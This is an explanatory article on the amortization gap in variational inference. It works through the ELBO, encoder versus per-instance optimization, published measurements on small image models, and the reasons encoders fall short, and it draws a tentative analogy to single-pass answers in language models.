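# The amortization gap in variational inference as a model of what a neural network knows in a single pass

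## What does it mean to amortize inference, and what is a single forward pass?

Variational inference is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for approximating probability distributions that would take too long to compute exactly. These methods search a chosen set of simple distributions for the one closest to the target. In the classic form, each new case requires a new search. Amortized inference replaces these searches with one neural network, which is trained once and then maps any case directly to an approximate answer. The network is fast but usually somewhat less accurate than a full search, and this loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap.

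Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to have a similar shortfall. A model often gets a question wrong when it has to answer immediately, but gets the same question right after writing out some reasoning. We don't yet know whether the two shortfalls are the same kind of thing, and stating that question properly takes a little mathematics.

### Hidden causes and the posterior

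Suppose a doctor sees a symptom and wants to know the disease. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2019) also uses this example. The disease is the latent (hidden) variable $z$, and the symptom is the observed variable $x$. A latent-variable model has two parts. The prior $p(z)$ is the probability of each disease before anyone examines the patient, and the likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability of the symptom given each disease. Their product is the joint probability $p(x, z)$.

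The doctor's question runs the other way, from symptom to disease. Its answer is the posterior, $p(z \mid x)$, which Bayes' theorem gives as

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x, z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_z p(x, z).$$

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain infection, and that 80% of infected patients run a fever, against 10% of the others. Then 8% of all patients have both the infection and a fever, and 9% have a fever without it. So $p(x) = 0.17$, and the posterior probability of infection given a fever is $0.08/0.17$, or about 0.47. (The infection makes a fever eight times likelier, and the odds are still slightly against it, because the infection is rare.)

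The denominator $p(x)$, which statisticians call the evidence, is the hard part to compute. Here it is a sum of only two terms, but if the patient might have any combination of thirty diseases, it has $2^{30}$ terms, more than a billion. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe the same problem for a standard clustering model in which each of $n$ data points belongs to one of $K$ clusters. The evidence is then a sum over $K^n$ possible assignments, and although each term is easy to compute, there are too many to add up. When $z$ is continuous and a neural network connects it to $x$, the sum becomes an integral that in general nobody can compute exactly, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*.

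A posterior of this sort is "intractable", meaning that it would take too much computation to work out. The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior completely, so a doctor who has both, and thirty diseases to consider, has all the necessary information but can't feasibly do the arithmetic.

### KL divergence, nats and the ELBO

Sampling is one way around the problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods take a long random walk through the possible values of $z$, designed to visit each value in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. According to Blei and colleagues, MCMC guarantees exact samples in the limit but tends to be slow, while variational inference tends to be faster but finds only an approximation to the posterior.

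"Close" needs a definition. Variational inference uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of an approximation $q(z)$ from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence used here is the average difference between the log probability that $q$ gives each value of $z$ and the log probability that the posterior gives it, with the values drawn from $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, and Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022) point out in *Amortized Variational Inference* that reversing the order would require averaging over the posterior, which nobody can compute. According to Blei and colleagues, the order used here generally produces approximations with too little variance, which makes them overconfident.

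KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a probability that is too low by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72), and equals about 1.44 bits.

So far this only moves the difficulty, because the formula for KL still contains the posterior and therefore the evidence. But the evidence does not depend on $z$. Writing the posterior as $p(x,z)/p(x)$ and splitting the logarithm gives

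$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x, z)] + \log p(x).$$

The first two terms contain only things that the model and the approximation supply directly. Flip their sign and the result is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x, z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)],$$

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

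Everything later depends on this last identity. For a given model and a given $x$, the left side is the same for every $q$, so changing $q$ to raise the ELBO by one nat lowers the KL divergence by exactly one nat. We can therefore reduce the KL divergence without computing it. Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

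In the fever example, suppose a hurried doctor puts the probability of infection at 0.8. The ELBO of that guess is $0.8 \ln(0.08/0.8) + 0.2 \ln(0.09/0.2)$, about −2.00 nats. The log evidence is $\ln 0.17$, about −1.77. The difference, 0.23 nats, is the KL divergence of the guess from the correct posterior of 0.47. We can compute both numbers in this toy problem, but in a real one we would have only the ELBO. We could use it to rank two guesses about the same patient, but not, by itself, to tell how far the better one is from the correct posterior.

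### One search per case, or one network for all of them

The traditional procedure treats each $x$ as a new problem. The approximation has some adjustable numbers, its variational parameters $\lambda$ (for a bell curve, the mean and the spread), and every data point gets its own set. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, the algorithm starts from a random $\lambda$, computes the direction in which the ELBO rises fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats:

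$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1} + \eta \, \nabla_\lambda \, \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda_{k-1}; x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is per-instance optimization. Each step means a computation back through the whole generative model (the network that connects $z$ to $x$), which gets expensive. Ganguly and colleagues add two further complaints: the number of parameters grows in line with the number of data points, and a new data point means running the optimization again.

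The alternative is to train a network, called the encoder, to output $\lambda$. It is also called an inference network, a recognition network or a recognition model. Its weights $\phi$ are the same for every input. Training adjusts them to raise the total ELBO over the training set, and doesn't require correct posteriors as targets. *Scaling Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (2016) describes the encoder as a feed-forward network that learns to predict the best variational parameters from the data, "with ELBO as its utility function".

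The two procedures differ in where the maximum stands:

$$\text{per instance:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lambda} \mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda; x)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{amortized:}\quad \max_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(\mathrm{enc}(x; \phi); x)\right]$$

Wu and colleagues describe the change as pulling the maximum out of the average. The amortized value can at most equal the per-instance value, because a single $\phi$ has to work for every $x$. Per-instance optimization is like a doctor working through the textbook for each patient, while the encoder is like the reflex a doctor has after twenty years on the ward. The next section covers the difference between the two values and how it splits into parts.

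*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, the best-known system of this kind. In its worked example, the encoder takes an image and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each hidden variable. The algorithm draws random noise $\epsilon$ and forms $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and a second network, the decoder, computes how probable the image is given that $z$. Because $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on the encoder, the training signal can pass back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ into the encoder, and both networks learn together from one ELBO. Kingma and Welling also tried a rival method that has no encoder and runs a sampler for each data point. They could not apply it efficiently to the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, which is tiny by current standards.

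### Where the word comes from

To amortize a debt is to pay it off in instalments, and accountants amortize a patent by spreading its price over the years of its use. Amortized inference similarly spreads the large amount of computation done in training over all later queries, so each query's share is small.

Papers on encoders commonly credit amortized inference to Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*. The phrase is at least a year older, since Goodman had already used it with Stuhlmüller and Taylor in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013). That paper starts from the observation that people recognize a word or a scene in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only "a single pass from perceptual evidence to deeper interpretation", yet human perception often resembles computationally intensive probabilistic inference. It proposes that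 minds and robots can do part of the work in advance because they face many similar problems. Its algorithm learned rough shortcuts from effects back to causes and used them to make proposals that an MCMC sampler could accept or reject, so even this early version corrected its fast guesses with a slower, case-by-case procedure. Large proposals did worse than plain sampling after little training, but sped it up after more.

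Gershman and Goodman were also writing about people. Their paper contains no trained encoder and concerns the reuse of stored conclusions. As an illustration, they use a picture of blotches that most viewers can't make out at first. Once viewers have found the Dalmatian in it, they see the dog immediately every time. In the first experiment, 146 people judged which officers in a military hierarchy would defect if bribed. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. Answers to the two questions were correlated when people met the easier one first (0.28), but there was no significant correlation when the order was reversed (−0.11). The first correlation is modest, but the effect of order is what the hypothesis predicts. In a second experiment, people responded faster where reuse was possible.

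Reuse of this kind is close to looking up a stored result and plugging it into a larger sum. A trained encoder reuses earlier work more loosely, since it produces outputs for inputs that never occurred in training. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) applied the word *amortize* to such a network in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, citing Gershman and Goodman. They had developed much the same method as Kingma and Welling, independently and at about the same time. The benefit they claimed was that inference at test time needs only a single pass through the recognition model, with no iteration. Kingma and Welling name the 1995 wake-sleep algorithm, by Geoffrey Hinton and others, as a forerunner. It also had a recognition model, but it trained its recognition and generative models on separate objectives that did not add up to a bound on the evidence.

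### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, a few digits. It assigns a probability to a text by predicting each token from the ones before it,

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Kim and colleagues write this formula for an older type of network. Most current language models keep the formula but compute it with a transformer. One run of this computation, called a forward pass, starts by turning each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and then a small network transforms the numbers at each position separately. The pass ends after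 the last layer, when the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The number of layers in a standard transformer is fixed before training, so a hard question gets as many sequential steps of computation per forward pass as an easy one. A longer prompt adds parallel computation within each layer, but not more layers.

To produce text, the software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs another pass. This is why it helps for a model to write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. If the model must answer 17 × 23 immediately, the pass that follows the question has to produce 391, or at least its beginning. If the model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, later passes only have to add the two results. Each written token feeds into the next pass, so the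 number of computing steps that can follow one another (the serial depth) grows with the length of the chain.

Here, a single-pass answer is one with no written reasoning before it, and a reasoned answer is one that follows a chain of thought. An answer of $m$ tokens takes $m$ passes, so "single pass" is strictly accurate only for one-token answers, such as a yes or no, the letter of a multiple-choice option, or a short number. If the vocabulary splits 391 into two tokens, the second pass has the first digits as input. An immediate answer that runs to a paragraph takes perhaps a hundred passes, and its early sentences can serve as a chain of thought without looking like one. One-token answers are therefore the clean test of a single pass, and longer answers give less direct evidence about it.

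Several researchers have compared language models to encoders, some more literally than others. A developer trains a language model once, and afterwards the model produces each token with a fixed amount of layered computation. A chain of thought uses extra computation on one question, much as per-instance optimization does on one $x$. It is less clear whether a language model has counterparts to a posterior that a stated probabilistic model fixes in advance and an ELBO that scores every guess against that posterior in nats. It is also unclear whether the immediate answer relates to the reasoned answer as the encoder's guess relates to the optimized one.

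## What is the amortization gap, and how is it measured?

An encoder uses the same weights for every input, so its approximation for a particular input is usually not the best one available. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) defined the resulting loss as the amortization gap and measured it in several small image models. Most later papers start from this definition.

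### The decomposition

Take a trained model and one input $x$. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the family of distributions that the method allows, for instance all bell curves. Write $q$ for the member of $\mathcal{Q}$ that the encoder outputs, $q^*$ for the member with the highest ELBO on this $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the ELBO. Then

$$\underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

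This equation is trivially true because $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$ cancels, but it is useful because it separates two sources of error. The approximation gap is the error that remains after a perfect search of the family, when no member matches the posterior. The amortization gap is the additional error from using the encoder's output instead of searching.

The ELBO falls short of the log evidence by exactly the KL divergence from the posterior, so the same decomposition also reads

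$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) + \left[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)\right],$$

where $p$ is short for $p(z \mid x)$. The amortization gap is thus a difference between two distances from the posterior. In general it is not the KL divergence between $q$ and $q^*$, although the two coincide when $q^*$ is the posterior itself.

The amortization gap can't be negative, on any single input or on average, because $q^*$ has the highest ELBO in the family by definition: $\mathcal{L}[q^*] \geq \mathcal{L}[q]$. An experiment can therefore find out how large the gap is, but a result of "searching is at least as good as the encoder" would be no discovery. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, prove a slightly stronger statement about whole datasets: the set of solutions open to an encoder is strictly smaller than the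 set open to per-instance optimization. If two data points are identical, separate searches may assign them different approximations, and an encoder cannot. (That freedom is worth something only in models where identical data points call for different answers.)

All three gaps are measured against the trained model's posterior, which may itself be wrong about the world. If the doctor's textbook overstates how common an infection is, a doctor who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly to its numbers will have an inference gap of zero but still overdiagnose the infection.

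### Two small examples

Suppose the hidden variable $z$ has the prior $N(0, 1)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation $x$ is $z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior is then $N(x/2, 1/2)$. Suppose also that the encoder always outputs the correct variance. It outputs the correct mean, $x/2$, when that mean is between −1 and 1, and otherwise outputs whichever of those limits is nearer.

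For two bell curves with the same variance $s^2$, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by $2s^2$. Here $2s^2 = 1$, so the loss in nats is the squared difference. At $x = 1$, the posterior mean and the encoder's output are both 0.5, so the loss is zero. At $x = 6$, the posterior mean is 3 and the encoder outputs 1, so the loss is $(1-3)^2 = 4$ nats. The log evidence at $x = 6$ is about −10.27, so the encoder's ELBO is about −14.27. All of this loss is amortization gap, because the posterior is a bell curve and the family contains every bell curve, so a search would have found it exactly.

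Averaged over all inputs, this encoder's gap is only about 0.03 nats. The clipping affects about 16% of the inputs that the model generates, mostly by a little, and an input as extreme as 6 occurs about once in 45,000 draws. An encoder can therefore be almost perfect on the quantity that training maximizes and still be badly wrong on unusual inputs. The published measurements below are also averages.

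An approximation gap can arise with no encoder involved. Suppose the posterior covers two hidden variables, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A factorized Gaussian, the usual family in variational autoencoders, has a separate bell curve for each variable and treats them as independent, so it can't represent the correlation. The best it can do is to shrink both variances from 1 to 0.36, which leaves a KL divergence of

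$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.36 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Keeping the correct variances would be worse, at about 1.27 nats. No distribution in this family loses less than 0.51 nats, so even a perfect encoder would lose that much.

### Limited encoders and unfinished training

The clipped encoder fails because it has no way to output a mean of 3. Another encoder might be capable of outputting 3 but still output 1, because its training stopped too soon. The 2018 definition counts both failures as amortization gap. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how these autoencoders converge, separates them. Let $\hat{q}$ be the output of the best encoder that the architecture allows. Then

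$$\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q] = \left(\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[\hat{q}]\right) + \left(\mathcal{L}[\hat{q}] - \mathcal{L}[q]\right).$$

*From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* keeps the name "amortization gap" for the first bracket and calls the second the optimization gap. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses the term narrowly, for the ELBO lost because the encoder is not expressive enough. The split makes sense for averages over a dataset, but on a single input the second bracket can be negative, because the encoder that is best overall may do worse there than the trained one.

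The narrow sense is better for theory, but it is hard to measure because we can't be sure we have found the best encoder of a given architecture. Comparing $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$ with $\mathcal{L}[q]$ gives only the sum of the two brackets. The measurements below are of that sum, so we continue to use "amortization gap" in the wide sense here.

### How to measure the gaps

The first step is to train a variational autoencoder in the normal way and then freeze the decoder, which fixes the posterior and the log evidence for every image. $\mathcal{L}[q]$ can then be computed easily by averaging over samples from the distribution the encoder outputs for an image. Cremer and colleagues used 5,000 samples.

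To find $q^*$, they optimized a separate approximation for each image without using the encoder. Each search started from the prior, with every mean at 0 and every variance at 1, and used Adam, a standard gradient method, to increase the ELBO. After every 100 steps they compared the average ELBO of those steps with the best average so far, and stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement.

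The log evidence is the difficult part. They estimated it in two ways. Importance weighting draws $k$ samples from $q$, weights each one, and averages the weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x, z_i)}{q(z_i \mid x)}\right].$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary ELBO, and as $k$ grows it approaches the log evidence. It can still be too low if $q$ misses a region where the posterior has a lot of probability, since few samples land there. Annealed importance sampling avoids this dependence on the encoder. It starts from samples of the prior and moves them through 10,000 intermediate distributions to the posterior, keeping a running weight for each sample. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 such chains per image, with ten small moves at each stage, or about ten million moves per image. They took the higher of the two estimates,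 since both methods give lower bounds, and computed the gaps by subtraction.

To check the estimates, they generated images from the model. The true $z$ is known for these images, so running the chains backward from it gives an upper bound on the log evidence. The upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nat for the two simpler datasets and within 1 nat for the third. The check applies to real images only if the generated ones resemble them.

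Errors in the log evidence don't affect the amortization gap, because $\log p(x)$ cancels in $\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$. The measured gap does depend on how well $q^*$ is optimized. As Margossian and Blei note, variational inference in practice finds only a local optimum, so the measured $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$ may be below the true one. Apart from sampling noise, a published amortization gap is therefore a lower bound. The same error makes the approximation gap look larger than it is.

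### The results of 2018

Cremer and colleagues used three sets of small images: MNIST; Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format; and a simplified CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in which they reduced each of the three colour values of a pixel to 0 or 1 ("3-bit CIFAR"). They simplified the photographs because they could not validate their evidence estimates on the original ones in reasonable time. The encoders for the first two datasets had two hidden layers of 200 units and described 50 hidden variables. With factorized Gaussian encoders, the averages in nats per image were:

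| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3-bit CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log evidence (estimated) | −89.80 | −97.47 | −816.90 |
| ELBO, best Gaussian for each image | −91.23 | −100.53 | −831.65 |
| ELBO, encoder's Gaussian | −92.57 | −104.75 | −869.12 |
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |
| Inference gap | 2.77 | 7.28 | 52.22 |

On MNIST the two gaps are about equal, and the difference is within the error of the evidence estimate. The amortization gap makes up 58% of the total on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on 3-bit CIFAR.

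Part of the growth comes from the size of the images, since a 3-bit CIFAR image has 3,072 binary values and an MNIST image has 784. But the amortization gap per binary value also rises, from about 0.0017 nats on MNIST to 0.0054 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.012 on 3-bit CIFAR. This fits the paper's interpretation that the gap is larger on harder data. Three datasets are limited evidence for a trend, though, and the CIFAR model had a different, convolutional architecture.

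The samples were also small, because optimizing each image separately takes a lot of computation. The averages cover 1,000 training images for each of the first two datasets and 100 for CIFAR, and the paper reports one figure per setting with no spread over repeated training runs. This is enough evidence to establish that a gap of 37 nats is real, but not to rank two gaps that differ by a tenth of a nat.

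### Changing the encoder

If the gap comes from the encoder, a better encoder should shrink it. Widening the hidden layers from 200 to 500 units lowered the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap did not fall on either dataset, and on Fashion-MNIST it rose from 3.06 to 3.65. The wider models also had newly trained decoders, and therefore different posteriors, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the encoder.

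A second experiment removed this problem. Cremer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST, kept its decoder fixed, and trained new encoders for it. They made these encoders deliberately poor by leaving out hidden layers, so each output was a weighted sum of pixels. With a factorized Gaussian, such an encoder had an inference gap of 45.13 nats, of which 43.22 were amortization gap. The best Gaussian for each image was only 1.91 nats from the log evidence, so the family contained good approximations to these posteriors that a linear encoder could not produce.

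Cremer and colleagues then gave the linear encoder a more flexible family, a normalizing flow. A flow takes a sample from a Gaussian and passes it through a series of learned, invertible transformations, so the resulting distribution can be curved or lopsided. The inference gap fell from 45.13 to 13.29 nats. Only 1.48 nats of that improvement came from the flexible family fitting the posteriors better, and the other 30.36 came from a smaller amortization gap. The transformations in a flow are themselves small neural networks with weights shared across all images, so adding a flow also enlarges the encoder. They point out that the gains earlier papers credited to flexible families may have come from reducing amortization error instead.

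This fixed-decoder experiment is the paper's strongest evidence that the encoder causes the gap, because the posterior stayed the same. We can't infer much from the size of this gap about the gap in normal practice, because people would choose a linear encoder only to make the gap large.

### The decoder adapts to the family

The approximation gaps in the table are fairly small for such a crude family. One reason is that joint training can raise the ELBO by changing the decoder so that its posteriors are easy to approximate.

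In *The Diffusion Encoder*, Premkumar and Lucioni (2026) illustrate this with a toy model in which $x$ is $z^2$ plus noise. A large $x$ could have come from $z = \sqrt{x}$ or $z = -\sqrt{x}$, so the posterior has two peaks and no single Gaussian fits it. They trained a Gaussian encoder together with a decoder that could learn any cubic polynomial, including the correct $z^2$, but the decoder came out mostly linear. A linear decoder is the wrong model of the data, but it gives a Gaussian posterior, which the encoder can match.

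The same effect appears in the image models. In the MNIST model that Cremer and colleagues trained with a Gaussian family, the best Gaussian was 1.43 nats from the log evidence. In a model trained with a flexible family of flows, the best flexible distribution was 1.44 nats away, but the best Gaussian that their search found was 24.60 nats away. The second model's posteriors were far from Gaussian because nothing in its training had pushed them to be Gaussian. More powerful decoders also adapted better to the Gaussian family. The Gaussian approximation gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder, 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

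A small gap can therefore mean either that inference is good or that the model has become simpler to suit the inference. The gap does not measure what the model loses by becoming simpler, which appears, if at all, as lower log evidence. Because the model can adapt in this way, the approximation gap of a trained autoencoder probably understates how poorly the variational family would fit a posterior that had not been shaped around it.

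### Images outside the training set

All the figures so far are for training images. Cremer and colleagues also tracked the gaps on held-out images (ones not used in training) during training on Fashion-MNIST, using subsets of 100. The approximation gap was about the same on both kinds of image, but the amortization gap became larger on the held-out ones. In every model they tried, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A larger encoder is the natural way to reduce the gap on training images, but on held-out images it reached a clearly lower ELBO than the model with a flow, with about the same log evidence. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) concludes that limiting the encoder's capacity can help, because an overly expressive encoder harms generalization.

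Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, tested this more directly. They took autoencoders trained for different lengths of time, froze the decoders, and retrained only the encoders on the test images. Performance on the MNIST test images got worse as training continued with the original encoders, but stayed almost flat with the retrained ones. So most of the overfitting was in the encoder, as the 2018 plots had suggested. Zhang and colleagues treat the encoder's overfitting as a separate quantity, the generalization gap of amortized inference, because the amortization gap already exists on training data. For a held-out image, the difference $\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$ includes both gaps.

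### Later measurements

An autoencoder can serve as a lossless compressor. The length of the compressed file is then approximately the negative ELBO in bits, so any amortization gap makes the file longer. Zhang and colleagues refined the encoder's output for each test image with a few gradient steps before compressing it. Seven steps reduced MNIST from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per pixel, and eight steps reduced full-colour CIFAR-10 from 4.602 to 4.585 bits per colour value. These reductions equal about 3 nats per MNIST image and 36 per CIFAR-10 image. They agree with the 2018 figures in order of magnitude, but the closeness of the match is partly luck, since the models and the CIFAR data were different, the images were held out, and so few steps would not have closed the gap completely. The reductions are modest as a share of the whole file, about 3% for MNIST and 0.4% for CIFAR-10.

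*Improving Inference for Neural Image Compression* (Yang, Bamler and Mandt, 2020) is about lossy compression, where the restored image need only be close to the original. The paper left a trained model unchanged and improved only the inference for each image, which was enough to set a new state of the art at the time. The amortization gap accounts for only part of the gain, because besides optimizing per image, the method also improved the rounding of the hidden variables and the coding.

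In the cleanest recent test, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026, *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*) generated 5,000 points from a known formula with two hidden variables and used that formula as the decoder, so decoder training could not affect the result. An encoder with only two hidden units reached an ELBO of −7.83. When a second network adjusted the encoder's weights for each input, the ELBO rose to −6.36. Both versions output factorized Gaussians, so the small encoder's amortization gap was at least 1.47 nats. An ordinary encoder with more hidden units reached about −6.40, which agrees with the 2018 finding that capacity matters. Pollastro and colleagues also report a higher ELBO on held-out images from MNIST and two other datasets, but the decoder kept training in those experiments, so the improvement can't be attributed to inference alone.

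The gap also occurs outside image models. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that infer an unknown function from $n$ measured points. When the encoder only averages its representations of the points, part of the amortization gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. If the encoder also averages products of the features, that part shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. Experiments gave roughly these rates, with exponents of −0.81 and −1.75.

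These later results support the existence of the gap, its rough size in small image models and its dependence on the encoder. They give much weaker support to the claim that it is usually larger than the approximation gap. Premkumar and Lucioni repeat that claim in 2026, but they cite earlier papers for it and don't test it themselves. Cremer and colleagues had made the claim only for the three datasets and the architectures they tried.

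## Why do encoders fall short of per-instance optimization?

An encoder can miss the best answer for three reasons. Its input may lack something that the best answer depends on. If the input is sufficient, the encoder's architecture may still be unable to compute the answer from it. And if the architecture is adequate, training may have failed to find the right weights, or found weights that work only on the training examples. These problems need different fixes. For example, a larger network can't supply a missing input, and it can make poor generalization worse.

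### When no function of the input is right

Margossian and Blei consider a dataset of $N$ points. Each point $x_n$ has its own hidden variable $z_n$, and all of them share some global parameters $\theta$. Let $\lambda_n^*$ be the variational parameters that per-instance optimization finds for point $n$. An encoder $f$ closes the amortization gap if

$$f(x_n) = \lambda_n^* \quad \text{for all } n.$$

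Finding a function $f$ that maps every data point to its best variational parameters is called the amortization interpolation problem, because $f$ has to pass through a set of given points. No such function exists if two data points are equal but have different best parameters.

Their main theorem shows that every simple hierarchical model has an ideal encoder. In such a model, the hidden variables are independent of one another once $\theta$ is known, and each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and on $\theta$. Conversely, among models that treat all data points alike, this is the only pattern of dependence that guarantees an ideal encoder for every choice of distributions.

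The proof uses a standard result for factorized approximations, that the optimal factor for $z_n$ is proportional to the exponential of the average of $\log p(\theta, z, x)$ over $\theta$ and the other hidden variables. In a simple hierarchical model, only two terms of $\log p(\theta, z, x)$ contain $z_n$: $\log p(z_n \mid \theta)$ and $\log p(x_n \mid z_n, \theta)$. The other data points affect the factor only through the approximation for $\theta$, which is the same for every $n$, so equal observations get the same optimal factor. If $z_n$ also depends directly on a neighbouring hidden variable, the neighbour adds a term that differs from point to point, and equal observations are no longer guaranteed the same factor.

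A linear example makes this clearer. Let $x_n$ be $\theta + \tau z_n$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with a flat prior on $\theta$ and a standard bell curve as the prior on each $z_n$. The best mean for $z_n$ is then

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the whole dataset. The answer for one point depends on all the others, but always through the same number, which the encoder can store as a constant. It needs only a slope, an intercept and a variance. Separate optimization of 10,000 points needs 20,000 numbers, and in a simulation of that size the encoder reached the same ELBO in about a tenth of the time.

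In the image models of the previous section, the posterior for an image also depends only on that image once the decoder is frozen, so an ideal encoder exists. The amortization gap of 37 nats on 3-bit CIFAR must therefore come from the architecture or the training.

In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each hidden variable $z_n$ is the previous observation $x_{n-1}$ plus noise, and $x_n$ is a noisy measurement of $z_n$. In the simplest version, with both noise variances equal to 1, the posterior for $z_n$ is a normal distribution with mean $(x_{n-1} + x_n)/2$ and variance 0.5. If $x_n = 2$, the correct mean is 1 when the previous observation was 0, and 3 when it was 4. An encoder that receives only $x_n$ has to output the same mean in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

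Margossian and Blei simulated 1,000 observations from such a series and trained encoders with two hidden layers. With the pair $(x_{n-1}, x_n)$ as input, layers of four units were enough to match per-instance optimization. With $x_n$ alone, layers of twenty units still fell short. (A huge network could memorize the answers for one dataset in which no value repeats, but that would be a lookup table, useless for the next dataset.)

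Adding a neighbouring observation to the encoder's input doesn't always suffice. In a hidden Markov model, each hidden variable depends on the previous one, so every observation affects the best estimate of every $z_n$, with more effect on the nearer ones. Suppose the chain starts at $z_1 \sim N(0,1)$, each step and each measurement adds noise of variance 1, and every observation in a long series equals 1. The best means are about 0.62, 0.85 and 0.94 for the first three hidden variables, and they approach 1 further along as the influence of the starting point fades. An encoder with a fixed window of neighbours receives only ones, so it can't reproduce these differences. The paper's proof uses a flat prior on the starting point, which would make all the means equal, but the version given here supports the same proposition. An encoder that received the whole series and the position $n$ could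 give the right means, but it might lose most of the saving from using a small shared function.

### What the encoder does about a missing input

An encoder that lacks an input still has to output something, and the ELBO determines what the best compromise is. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, worked out the answer. Write $C$ for the part of the data that the encoder receives and $\bar{C}$ for the rest. The best shared answer is

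$$\omega(z) \propto \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\bar{C} \mid C}\left[\log p(z \mid C, \bar{C})\right]\right).$$

This averages the log probabilities of the possible posteriors, which amounts to multiplying the posteriors together. The correct distribution for someone who knows only $C$ is a mixture, which averages the probabilities themselves. A mixture gives weight to any value that is plausible under at least one posterior, while a product is close to zero wherever any posterior is close to zero.

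In the saw example, suppose $x_n = 2$ and the unseen previous value is equally likely to have been 0 or 4. The two possible posteriors have means 1 and 3, each with variance 0.5. The best shared bell curve has mean 2 and variance 0.5, and it loses exactly 1 nat in either case. The mixture of the two posteriors also has mean 2, but its variance is 1.5, and a bell curve that wide would lose about 1.45 nats. So maximizing the ELBO gives an answer in the middle that is as narrow as if the encoder had seen the missing value.

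The shared answer can be as wide as the posteriors it stands in for, although Bayer and colleagues say it is always narrower. Averaging the log probabilities of bell curves averages their precisions (one divided by the variance), so posteriors of equal width give a shared answer of the same width. In their worked example, each posterior and the shared answer have variance 0.1. But the correct distribution without the missing input has variance 1 there, so the shared answer is still much too narrow.

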